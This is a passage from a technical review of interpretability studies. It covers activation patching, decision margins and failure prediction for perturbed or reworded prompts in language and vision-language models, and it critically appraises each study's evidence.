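This is zero if the two effects are additive. In the first row of the table, where the readout is 4 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, it is −2 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 6, as large as the entire effect of the perturbation.

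Kadu and colleagues measured this interaction in GPT-2 small, on sentences that introduce Mary and John, mention John again as the giver of a drink, and stop just before the recipient's name. Earlier research had found heads that copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output, and other heads that steer them away from the repeated name. In a typical run, the interaction was 2.62% of a copying head's own effect, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. Adding the separate effects is therefore a good approximation for these heads. But the researchers fixed the copying head's output themselves, so their measurement excludes the normal route by which the steering heads influence it.

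### Noise and matched swaps

The results also depend on how the input is perturbed. Some researchers add strong random noise to the vectors for the important words, while others swap in words of the same kind and token length, as with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effect of restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the landmark's name peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak was barely visible with swaps and, depending on the setting, two to five times higher with noise.

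They repeated the comparison on GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the two methods identified different sets of heads as important. They suggest that noise puts the network into a state that ordinary text never produces. On clean sentences, the copying heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. A swap preserved this pattern with the names exchanged, but noise split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the steering heads' contribution recovered the whole readout after a swap (1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). This is good evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. But noise does not always exaggerate localization, since swaps gave more sharply localized results on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

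The choice of which word to change also matters. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second mention of the repeated name, they missed most of the copying heads, but when they altered the first two names, they found all three with almost every method. A patching map describes the difference between two particular inputs. An operator worried about typos should therefore use the text with the typo for the perturbed run, because a map made with random noise could point to other layers.

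Many studies patch a window of several neighboring layers at once to get a stronger signal. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP blocks gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the blocks' separate effects. A window can reveal effects that single-layer patches miss, but its peak measures the effect of the whole window, not the layer at its center.

Patching experiments also need a control for the source of the patch. Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, studied prompts with misleading wrappers that made Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B give wrong answers to math problems. Clean activations often restored the right answer, but in some settings they had no clear advantage over random vectors. In those cases, disrupting the layer may have been enough to restore the answer. Researchers therefore need to compare clean activations with random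 vectors, zeros and activations from other layers before concluding that the clean content caused the recovery.

### Patching image tokens

Vision-language models turn a picture into a series of visual tokens, which the language part either processes along with the text or reads through separate attention layers. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) patched five such models on questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. They added noise with three times the tokens' standard deviation to all the visual tokens at the input, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then restored the output of one attention or MLP block at a time and measured the correct answer's score minus the incorrect answer's score. Noise this strong removes nearly all the visual information, so the map shows which blocks carry any information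 from the picture. It may differ from a map for a slight blur or an adversarial perturbation.

They also restored whole groups of blocks together. On average, the joint effect was only 0.32 times the sum of the separate effects' magnitudes, which they interpret as strong redundancy. Redundancy is a likely cause, but the ratio can't establish that, because effects in opposite directions also lower the ratio. If one block adds 1 to the readout and another subtracts 1, the joint effect and the ratio are both 0, even if the blocks are independent. In one of their two groups, 17% to 39% of the separate effects on questions the models answered correctly were not positive, so some cancellation probably occurred.

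To do with images what matched word swaps do with text, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, paired photographs that differ in one labeled respect, such as a puppy and a goat, both lying on grass. They ran BLIP and LLaVA on one image and copied in activations from the run on the other image, for example at the word "puppy" in the question. Both runs use the same question, so its tokens line up even when the photographs don't. The image pairs pointed to MLP blocks in the early and middle layers, while using noise instead pointed only to the last.

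Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the image pairs more reliable, partly because other research also finds that middle layers are important. That argument is somewhat circular if the aim is to discover which layers matter. They have stronger evidence from images in which a generative model changed one property and kept the rest of the scene. These images gave a map similar to the one from the paired photographs.

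### Failures on reworded math problems

Most of these maps come from perturbations chosen to expose a known mechanism. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han and colleagues instead patched failures caused by harmless rewording. They made 677 pairs from GSM8K, a standard test set of grade-school math problems, each with an original problem and a variant that has the same answer. They changed the characters' names in 341 pairs and the format of numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". A flip is a pair in which the model solves the original but not the variant.

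The experiment used the first 60 flips (answers that changed when the problem was reworded) for each of three models. Patching replaced the reworded problem's activations with the original's, one layer at a time, at the token positions where the two versions diverged. The attempted repairs were either fine-tuning selected layers or adding a steering vector, the average difference between activations for original and reworded problems.

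| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Flips, changed names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips, changed number formats | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Flips recovered by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Flips recovered by the best repair | 16 of 305 (5.2%) | 27 of 222 (12.2%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |
| Label for the model's failures | Distributed | Localized | Entangled |

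The flip rates for number formats are surprisingly high. Labiosa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on the same kind of problems and found that inserted, swapped or mistyped characters made only 10% to 13% of its correct answers wrong. Changed number formats may really be more disruptive, but the scoring could also have counted some right answers as wrong. Labiosa and colleagues had such a scoring error when a limit on answer length cut off the model's reasoning.

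### The Cascading Amplification Index

Han and colleagues also asked whether growth across layers predicts a flip. They read a prediction from each layer with the logit lens and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original and reworded problems. Let Δₗ be this divergence at layer l, L the last layer, and l₀ the first layer at which the top predicted token differs. The Cascading Amplification Index (CAI) is the share of steps after l₀ at which the divergence increases:

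CAI = (number of layers l from l₀ to L − 1 with Δₗ₊₁ > Δₗ) / (L − l₀)

If the divergences from l₀ onward are 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40, three of the four steps are increases and the CAI is 0.75. The CAI does not depend on the size of each step. A rise from 0.10 to 0.14 in four equal steps has a CAI of 1, while a jump from 0.10 to 0.90 followed by a slow decline to 0.75 over three steps has a CAI of 0.25, even though its final divergence is far larger.

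That may be one reason the CAI predicts flips only weakly. Its AUROC was 0.679 for Mistral, 0.593 for Llama-3 and 0.560 for Qwen. For Qwen, the first layer at which the predictions differed was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.605. In all three models, the flipped problems diverged on average about two layers earlier than the others.

Divergence at the last layer is also linked to changed answers partly by definition, because the prediction there is the model's actual output. In Mistral, the average divergence for flipped problems was about 1.7 times that for stable ones at layer 4 and 9.9 times at the last layer.

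The CAI would be of little use as a monitor anyway, because it requires both the original problem and the reworded one. Garg and Beck trained linear probes that need only the corrupted prompt's activations after the first block. The probes predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.78 across the models and tasks they tested, although the corruptions were more severe than rewording.

### Whether the labels follow from the evidence

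Han and colleagues call a model's failures localized if patching recovers more than half of them. If patching recovers fewer than a tenth, they call the failures distributed when attention blocks matter more than MLP blocks, and entangled when MLP blocks matter more.

The patch has a much higher recovery rate on Llama-3 than on the other two models, and the difference is too large to be a sampling accident. If the 60 flips were a random sample, the 95% interval for the recovery rate would be about 59% to 81% for Llama-3, 2% to 14% for Mistral and 0% to 6% for Qwen. The first 60 flips are not quite a random sample, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

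It is less clear what that something is. If a rewording changes the answer through two positions or layers, and both must be restored to reverse the change, patching one layer at a time will fail even though the damage is confined to two places. The researchers would have to patch combinations of layers to distinguish this from widespread damage. They also do not explain how they matched positions when a rewording changed the number of tokens, and the three models divide text into tokens differently. Patching may also be less reliable on two of these model families. When Labiosa and colleagues restored every layer, they recovered 90% of failures in Llama-3-8B but only 67% in Qwen2.5-7B and at most 65% in Mistral.

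The distinction between "distributed" and "entangled" has much weaker support. It comes from zero-ablation, which means setting the output of one attention or MLP block to zero and checking whether the right answer returns. In Mistral, zeroing an attention block restored the right answer for 27 of the 60 flips, and zeroing an MLP block restored it for 21. In Qwen, the numbers were 24 and 29. The two labels therefore depend on differences of six and five problems.

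These numbers are also hard to reconcile with the patching results. Deleting a block's output fixed at least 21 of Mistral's failures, but inserting clean activations fixed only 3. In Qwen, deletion fixed at least 24 and clean activations fixed none. One explanation is that many of these answers were so close to changing that almost any disturbance could change them back. A flip counted as recovered if deletion worked at even one layer, so each flip had many chances to recover by accident. If deleting a block had a 2% chance of fixing an answer at each of 32 layers, and the layers were independent, 48% of the flips would count as recovered. The study has no control that could settle this, such as deleting the same blocks on problems the model solves and counting how many answers break. Han and colleagues acknowledge that zero-ablation may not reflect the network's natural causal structure.

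They regard the repair rates as validation because Llama-3, the model with "localized" failures, was the easiest to repair. But the best method still left almost 88% of Llama-3's failures in place. Llama-3's advantage over Mistral is larger than chance would usually produce, but its advantage over Qwen, 12.2% against 7.2%, could be chance. Each label also applies to only one model, so any other difference between the models could explain the order. A better test would apply the same repair to other layers of Llama-3. If it worked equally well there, locating the failure would not have helped to fix it.

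## Why a larger difference can matter less: direction and decision margin

A perturbation changes the answer if it moves the readout far enough for another answer to win. The size of the difference between the two runs does not determine how far the readout moves or how far it has to move.

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found that large changes in activation often left the answer unchanged in Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model that answered multiple-choice questions about pictures. When they wrote a line such as "Answer is X" on the picture, the model's final-layer activation moved on average 78% as far, by cosine distance, as it would for an unrelated picture, but the answer changed in only 19% of trials. The 78% includes those trials, and the model was generating text freely when they measured it, so different wording may explain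 some of the movement. Shifting the picture by a few pixels moved the activation only 4% as far, and it changed 694 right answers to wrong ones and 618 wrong answers to right ones.

### The decision margin

In a multiple-choice question, the model scores each option. The decision margin is the score of the right option minus the highest score among the wrong ones. If the right option scores 9 and the others score 7, 3 and 2, the margin is 2. A perturbation that lowers the margin by 3 changes the answer here, but wouldn't change it if the margin were 10.

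In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how well the margin predicts which answers will change. They edited up to about 10% of the words in French multiple-choice questions by removing apostrophes or accents or adding keyboard typos. They then ran the questions through six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their margin is the probability of the model's top answer minus that of the runner-up, so it can be computed without knowing the right answer. They sorted the answers that were correct before the edits into four equal groups by margin. In the smallest model, the group with the smallest margins contained 63% to 73% of the answers that the edits made wrong. In the other five models, it contained 83% to 97%. If the margin were irrelevant, the share would be about 25%.

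Most correct answers with small margins stayed correct. In Qwen3-32B, the heavier edits made 79 of about 2,710 correct answers wrong. Of those 79, 74 were in the group with the smallest margins, but they were only about 11% of the answers in that group.

### Splitting the difference into two parts

To describe what happens to a difference between two layers, Hu and colleagues split it into a part along the incoming difference and a part at right angles to it. Let δ be the difference that enters a window of layers, and c what the window adds to it, so that the outgoing difference is δ + c. The amount of c that lies along δ, as a fraction of δ, is

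q = (δ · c) / ‖δ‖².

Subtracting this part leaves r = c − qδ, which is at right angles to δ. Its relative size is ρ = ‖r‖ / ‖δ‖. The outgoing difference is then

δ + c = (1 + q)δ + r.

Because the two parts are at right angles, their squared lengths add up. Dividing by ‖δ‖² gives the squared gain:

gain² = (1 + q)² + ρ².

A negative q means the window cancels some of the incoming difference, and q = −1 means it cancels all of it. A large ρ means the window has created a difference in directions where there was none. The gain combines q and ρ but does not indicate which way r points.

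Suppose the incoming difference is (1, 0) and the decision margin changes by 4 times the second coordinate of the outgoing difference. Three possible windows have these effects:

| Added by the window | q | ρ | Outgoing difference | Gain | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | +2 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | −2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

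If the clean margin is 1.5, only the window in the second row changes the answer, even though it shrinks the difference. The window in the third row doubles the difference but does not change the answer. With two coordinates, r can point in only two directions, but the activations of Gemma 4 31B have 5,376 entries, which leaves 5,375 dimensions at right angles to δ.

In real rewrites, most of the extra growth seen in failures is at right angles. Hu and colleagues studied 54 questions for which some rewrites broke Qwen3-32B's answer and others did not. Between layers 52 and 54 of the model's 64, the squared gain was on average 0.44 higher for the failures, and ρ², the part at right angles, was 0.38 higher. Between layers 54 and 56, however, ρ² was slightly lower for the failures, so the gap does not grow steadily toward the output.

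### Predicting which rewrites fail

Hu and colleagues combined the margin with two measures of size to predict failures. They took 500 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, each with six published rewrites, and kept the questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Their score is a logistic regression:

log-odds of failure = b₀ + b₁ × clean margin + b₂ × incoming difference + b₃ × gain

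They measured the clean margin on the original question, and the other two features at the last token of the prompt. In each test, they fitted the weights on data that excluded the type of rewrite or the questions being tested.

| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 399 | 428 |
| Rewrites | 2,394 | 2,568 |
| Failures | 193 (8.1%) | 185 (7.2%) |
| AUROC, clean margin alone | 0.869 | 0.787 |
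| AUROC, all three features | 0.953 | 0.910 |

In Qwen, the clean margin alone accounts for most of the improvement over guessing. The size of the difference at the middle layer had an AUROC of 0.462, slightly worse than guessing.

The clean margin is the same for all six rewrites of a question, so it can identify fragile questions but not the rewrites that break them. The other two features, incoming difference and gain, help identify those rewrites. Across 625 pairs of a failed and a harmless rewrite of the same question, the failed one had the larger incoming difference in 68% of pairs and the larger gain in 78%. The sum of the two standardized features ranked 81% of the pairs correctly.

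The figure of 0.953 is probably somewhat too high, because Hu and colleagues chose the window from layer 52 to 54 after scanning several layers on the same questions. Windows that ended at layers 48, 50, 52 and 56 had AUROCs between 0.877 and 0.923. In Gemma, the best window was much earlier, from layer 38 to 45 of 60.

They then applied the Qwen score, with its window and weights unchanged, to rewrites of questions from ReClor, a test of logical reading. The score's AUROC was 0.926, lower than the 0.956 of the clean margin alone. Replacing the gain with the size of the outgoing difference raised the AUROC to 0.978, but they thought of this only after seeing the first result. Only 15 of the 604 rewrites failed, so chance could explain the order of the three numbers. The average predicted risk of failure was 10.0%, four times the actual rate of 2.5%, so an alarm threshold set on MMLU would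 probably have produced far too many alarms.

A larger test on new questions was more favorable. A program generated rewrites of 241 unused MMLU questions and repeatedly kept those with the highest predicted risk, without using Qwen's answers to them. Of the four riskiest rewrites per question, 20.0% failed, compared with 2.5% of the rewrites chosen for low risk. Among the riskiest rewrites, the full score had an AUROC of 0.886 and the clean margin 0.709. But gain alone would predict failure poorly. Across all rewrites tested in this search, the average gain was 1.80 for failures and 1.58 for harmless rewrites, so amplification was normal in both groups.

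Some of the original MMLU failures may not be mistakes. When Hu and colleagues had an AI system check the rewrites of 100 questions, three of the six types of rewrite did not pass its strict test for preserving the task. The score ranked failures about equally well among the rewrites that passed (AUROC 0.953), but only 19 of those rewrites were failures.

### Changing the direction while keeping the size

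None of the three features describes direction, so good predictions from them can't show whether direction matters. A fair test has to compare changes of equal size. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changes to the activation's own direction with changes to its length that move it equally far.

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of direction by editing Qwen's activation at layer 54. In a failed rewrite, they replaced the direction of r with the direction from a harmless rewrite of the same question. They kept the incoming difference, q and ρ fixed, so the gain stayed the same. They also did the reverse, giving a harmless rewrite the direction from a failed one. As a control, they turned r by the same angle toward random directions.

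| | Direction from the other rewrite | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Failed answers repaired | 33 of 44 (75%) | about 39% |
| Correct answers broken | 15 of 44 (34%) | about 1% |

The random edits repaired many answers but broke almost none, probably because turning r away from a harmful direction helps whatever the new direction is, while few directions are harmful enough to break a correct answer. The swaps had a larger effect than the random edits, which is strong evidence that direction matters at a fixed gain. The percentages do not apply to failures in general, because the experiment included only questions that had both kinds of rewrite and edits that 16-bit numbers could represent accurately. Only seven ReClor questions qualified, and the swaps repaired five of the seven failures and broke two of the seven correct answers.

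An experiment on Gemma showed that shrinking the difference more does not necessarily repair more answers. Hu and colleagues edited the activation at layer 38 and let the model compute layer 45 normally. They used either the correction from a different type of rewrite of another question or a mirror image of that correction. Both edits had the same length and left the activation equally far from the clean one. For failed rewrites, the mirror images reduced the difference at layer 45 by an average of 2.17, compared with 0.92 for the original corrections. But the mirror images repaired 3 of 96 trials, while the original corrections repaired 5.

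### Repairing one attention block

The swaps altered the whole activation at the last token. Hu and colleagues also tried patching the output of a single attention or MLP block. In their first attempt, on 244 ReClor rewrites, they restored the clean output of one selected block. This reduced the difference at layer 54 by about 10%, but the average effect on the margin was indistinguishable from zero for each of the three types of rewrite. Only three of the 244 rewrites had failed, and the patch repaired none of them.

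The exploratory data suggest that the average was so small because opposite effects canceled. A rewrite can make a question easier or harder, and restoring the clean output tended to help when the rewrite had lowered the margin and to hurt when the rewrite had raised it.

The researchers therefore changed the selection rule to consider only failures, fixed it in advance, and tested it on 250 new questions. The rule selected the attention block of layer 54. Moving its output at the last token to the clean value repaired 13 of 27 failures, while 108 random changes of the same size, four for each failure, repaired none. This is good evidence that the direction of the correction matters. However, each type of rewrite had at most 11 failures, and the researchers had set a minimum of 20 for interpreting the types separately. The average effect over all the rewrites was again close to zero, so the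 patch would not be useful as a correction for every request.

### The same failure under a different answer order

These repairs may work simply because the clean output carries the letter of the right answer. To test this, Hu and colleagues rotated the options of the new questions through all four positions, so that the right answer appeared once under each letter. They kept 189 questions that Qwen answered correctly in every order, with 538 rewrites. For each order, they reran the clean question and computed a new correction from it.

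| Correction | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| From the same question, in the current order | 16 of 37 |
| From another question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 attempts |
| From another question with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 attempts |
| Random direction | 0 of 148 attempts |

The letter alone explains little of the effect, since corrections that shared it repaired only 7% of cases, compared with 43% for the question's own correction. But the clean output contains information tied to the letter. When the researchers inserted the clean output from the original order into a run with a different order, the model chose the letter that had been correct in the original order in 25% of cases, compared with 0.5% without the edit. These edits were typically five times as large as the usual correction, which may have contributed to the result.

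The 37 failures came from 32 rewrites. Of these, 28 failed in only one of the four option orders, three failed in two, one failed in three, and none failed in all four. Whether a rewrite causes a failure therefore usually depends on the order of the options. The harmful direction may change with the order, but the clean margin can change too, and a rewrite may fail only in the order where that margin is smallest. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations or show whether a correction computed in one order would work in another at its normal size, so there is little basis for training a monitor to look for one fixed "failure direction".

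### What a monitor can measure

The features differ in what they require, and a monitor in normal operation has neither a clean copy of the input nor the right answer:

| Feature | Requires a clean run | Requires the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the top answer over the runner-up | no | no |
| Size of the incoming difference | yes | no |
| Gain across the window | yes | no |
| Estimated change in the margin | yes | yes |

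The last feature accounts for direction. It estimates the change in margin by multiplying the difference at a layer by the margin's gradient, which describes how the margin responds to tiny changes in each entry of the activation. At layer 32 of Qwen, an estimate of this kind predicted failures with an AUROC of only 0.683 and almost never predicted a loss larger than the margin. At layer 54, adding such an estimate to the other three features raised the AUROC on ReClor from 0.974 to 1.000, though Hu and colleagues had only 14 failures in this test. Layer 54 is also only ten layers before the output, so the estimate there is close to measuring the loss of margin that defines a failure. Even so, the last token's activation at layer 54 does not carry the whole effect. Rewriting the question changed the margin by 1.15 on average, and copying only that activation into the clean run gave a change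 that was off by 0.39 on average.

The margin is much easier to obtain. On a question that the model answers correctly, the clean margin is the lead of the top option over the runner-up, which an operator can read from the output without recording any activations. The operator can therefore use it to identify answers that a small edit might change. But if the input has already been perturbed, the monitor measures the lead in the perturbed run, and if the perturbation changed the answer, that is the lead of a wrong answer.

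The same lead or probability can also correspond to different accuracy before and after a perturbation. Yu and colleagues looked at answers to which Qwen3-14B gave a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. The average probability was about 0.46 on both the original and the heavily edited questions, but 51% of the answers were correct on the original questions and only 34% on the edited ones. For answers with a probability above 0.8, accuracy was similar before and after the edits.

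## Do the methods point to the same layers?

Measuring divergence takes two runs of a model, while patching takes another run for every layer tested. If both methods ranked the layers the same way, an operator could skip the patching. Labiosa and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They found nearly opposite rankings in the two models where their patching was reliable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the correlations.

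### Three maps of one model

Labiosa and colleagues studied Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. They applied their six kinds of typo-like damage to GSM8K math problems and mapped each model's layers in three ways.

The first map shows Layer-Wise Representation Divergence (LRD). To compute it, they average a layer's activations over all tokens in each run and take the cosine distance between the two averages:

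LRD = 1 − cos(average clean activation, average perturbed activation)

The longest vectors dominate such an average. If a token unaffected by the typo has a much longer activation vector than the others, LRD stays low even where the activations of the damaged words have changed completely.

The second map shows patching recovery, defined here as the share of failed problems that the model solved again after the researchers restored the clean activation at one layer.

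The third map comes from adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Each adapter covered a window of about five layers and was trained on perturbed problems with correct solutions. The map shows how much each adapter changed accuracy on perturbed problems.

### Two propagation patterns

The divergence maps showed two patterns. In "spike-and-suppress", divergence is large in the first layers and later layers remove part of it. In "late-accumulation", divergence starts small and grows toward the output. The table shows the share of the initial divergence that had disappeared by the last layer, with growth apparently counted as 0%.

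| Model | Pattern | Homophones | Other five perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Spike-and-suppress | 57% | 35% to 60% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Spike-and-suppress | 52% | 21% to 39% |
| Llama-3-8B | Late accumulation | 35% | 0% to 4% |
| Mistral-7B | Late accumulation | 38% | 0% to 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Late accumulation | 40% | 0% to 5% |

The distinction is less clear for homophones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the divergence they caused was 40% lower at the last layer than at the start, but its average over the deepest third of the layers was 2.24 times its average over the first third. Both can be true if the divergence drops sharply after the first layer and then grows again. The label therefore depends partly on which layers are compared.

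Late accumulation was stronger in larger models of the same family. The ratio of divergence in the deepest third of the layers to that in the first third, averaged over the six perturbations, was 1.59 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.90 in the 7B model and 4.10 in the 14B model. It also rose from 2.08 in Llama-3.2-1B to 5.29 in Llama-3-8B, but those models come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause. The shape of the divergence curve hardly depended on the task in Phi-3.5 and Mistral, the two models tested. The curves for math problems, multiple-choice questions and reasoning puzzles had rank correlations above 0.95.

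When characters were inserted, swapped or mistyped, Llama-3's divergence at the last layer was four to five times as large as Phi-3.5's. Yet Llama-3 lost only 10% to 13% of its correct answers, while Phi-3.5 lost 28% to 40%. Ranking the two models by divergence would therefore wrongly identify Llama-3 as the more fragile.

### A control for patching

Restoring the clean activations at every layer at once should reproduce the clean run and repair every failure. Labiosa and colleagues used this as a control and treated a model's patching map as confirmed only if full restoration repaired at least 80% of failures. Phi-3.5 passed with 100% and Llama-3 with 90%. Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral and Gemma failed, with Qwen closest at 67%.

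A model doesn't fail this control just because the damage is spread over many layers, since the patch restores all of them. The shortfall more likely comes from the procedure, such as copying activations between texts whose tokens don't line up. This affects how to interpret the near-zero recovery that *Fragile Reasoning* reports, without a control of this kind, for Qwen2.5-7B and an earlier version of Mistral-7B. A ceiling of 67% could not by itself reduce recovery to 0 of 60, but it is a reason to doubt that the failures are as widespread as the label "distributed" implies.

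The larger Qwen2.5-14B passed the control with 85%. Patching a single layer recovered about 73% of its failures when the layer was in the first third of the network, 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last third. Random patches recovered 20.5%, so part of the recovery may come simply from disturbing the network.

### How strong the anti-correlation is

Patching worked best at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5. In Llama-3, recovery peaked at layer 1 and stayed above the baseline through layer 8. The rank correlations between the maps, computed across layers, were:

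| Model | Passes the control | Divergence and patching | Divergence and adapter benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | yes | −0.88 | −0.55 |
| Llama-3-8B | yes | −0.72 | +0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | no | −0.75 | +0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | +0.03 | +0.41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | no | +0.39 | +0.09 |

The main weakness is the small sample size. Neighboring layers have similar values, so a model's 32 layers count as far fewer than 32 independent observations. Labiosa and colleagues estimate the effective number at only 3 to 5 per correlation. With five independent observations, a perfectly reversed ranking occurs by chance once in 120 tries, and with three, once in 6. The reported p-values below 0.001 are therefore hard to trust.

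Any curve that rises with depth is anti-correlated with any curve that falls, and patching recovery can fall with depth for a reason unrelated to typos. If the patch covers the whole prompt, patching at layer 2 restores clean keys and values in almost every layer, while patching at layer 28 restores them only in the last few. Recovery would then be highest in the early layers regardless of where the perturbation had its effect.

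The rank correlation of −0.88 for Phi-3.5 is puzzling for another reason. Divergence and patching recovery are both high near the start of the network, which would suggest a positive correlation. A value of −0.88 is still possible if divergence drops sharply after the first layer or two and then rises slowly, because a rank correlation gives one large spike no more weight than any other layer. But in that case, the largest divergence is right next to the layers where patching works best.

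The results are good evidence that divergence cannot substitute for patching in these two models, but much weaker evidence that the two methods systematically give opposite results.

### Where failing and surviving inputs separate

The comparison closest to monitoring is between perturbed problems that a model got wrong and those it still got right. At each layer, Labiosa and colleagues computed Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' average divergence divided by the standard deviation. In Phi-3.5, d was near zero through layer 14 for most perturbations. It rose at layers 20 to 27 and was largest at layers 28 to 32, where it was about 0.4 to 0.6, or about 0.9 for homophones. In the other four models, d was also largest in deep layers.

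Restoring the clean activation at layers 1 to 8 repaired the most failures in Phi-3.5, but divergence at those layers hardly differed between inputs that failed and inputs that survived. This may be because a typo causes similar initial damage in both groups, and later layers compensate for it only in the inputs that survive. A monitor based on divergence would have to measure it in the late layers.

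Such a monitor would not be very accurate even there. If both groups follow normal distributions with equal variance, a d of 0.4 to 0.6 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.66, and a d of 0.9 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.74. The monitor would also need the clean version of every input.

Early layers can still contain signs of failure that LRD misses. Garg and Beck's probes on the first block predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.78, and probes on slightly later layers were barely better. Of the 10% of inputs with the highest predicted risk, 58% to 77% failed, and these made up 16% to 33% of all failures. However, Garg and Beck pooled inputs with very different amounts of damage, so the probes may have predicted failure partly by estimating how badly a text was corrupted. That would be less useful for telling apart two texts with the same number of typos.

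### Adapters and the disruption of later layers

The adapter experiments tested whether the layers where patching shows clean information would help most are also a good place to train a repair. The table shows the average change in accuracy on perturbed problems, in percentage points, over three training runs per window of layers. Qwen has only 28 layers, so its windows differ slightly and appear in brackets.

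| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −6.4 | −4.0 |
| 10–14 (8–11) | −5.3 | | −7.8 |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −2.7 | −3.4 |
| 20–24 (20–23) | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 27–31 (24–27) | +0.2 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −9.9 | −13.6 |

Almost every adapter reduced accuracy, and the only exceptions were the deepest ones. Adapters had little effect on Gemma. In Mistral, adapters reduced accuracy in every window, but Labiosa and colleagues attribute this to a learning rate that was too high for the model, because one adapter trained at a lower rate had almost no effect.

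They propose "cascade disruption" as the explanation. An adapter changes the activations for every input, including clean ones, so all later layers receive inputs they did not learn to handle. Patching avoids this problem because it inserts exactly the right activation for one input. To test the idea, they compared the adapted and original models on clean problems. The activations were identical before the adapter's window and differed in every layer after it. The total difference was largest for the earliest windows.

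Cascade disruption only partly explains the results. If damage increased with the number of later layers, adapters in layers 0 to 4 should have done the most harm, but in all three models somewhat deeper adapters did more. The total difference is also a sum over more layers for an early window, so it would tend to be larger there anyway. Across six windows per model, the correlation between the total difference and the change in accuracy was between −0.43 and −0.66, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

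The results also don't support the claim that the layers identified by patching are the worst places for an adapter. In Phi-3.5, those layers fall in the two mildest of the first four windows. Qwen's worst window, layers 8 to 11, was chosen by a different method. Labiosa and colleagues had predicted in advance that it would be the best window, based on the effective rank of the weights and the size of their gradients, which had correlated with adapter benefit in three models.

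Training may also have taught the models a worse way of writing solutions. Adapters on all layers also reduced accuracy on clean problems by 8 to 14 points. However, adapters tested on multiple-choice questions had almost no effect, apart from a 1.8-point loss in one window of Phi-3.5. Cascade disruption could also explain these results if small errors build up over a long answer.

Labiosa and colleagues recommend placing adapters in the deepest layers by default. This may not hold outside language models. Research on surgical fine-tuning, which retrains only some layers of an image classifier, finds that the best layers to retrain depend on the type of distribution shift.

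### Causal tracing and editing

An earlier study found that locating information in a model does not show where to change it. Causal tracing is activation patching on facts, with noise added to the name of the fact's subject, such as a city. ROME, a method for editing facts, changes a single MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. ROME's developers chose which layer to edit from average causal tracing results.

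Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this choice makes sense for individual facts. They took 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited each one separately at nine different layers. The tracing effect of a layer was the recovery of the true answer's probability after they restored the MLP outputs in a window of five layers around it. They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible increase:

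edit score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

If editing works best where a fact is stored, edits should score higher at layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between edit score and tracing effect was −0.13, and it was close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues then used regressions to predict the edit score from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both. A regression's R² is the share of the variation in edit scores that it explains.

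| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1 percentage points of the variation. These numbers exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Much of the 0.947 probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also holds for whether an edit carried over to reworded prompts, where scores had more room to vary. Hase and colleagues found that the layer alone explained 27.9% of the variation in this measure, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%.

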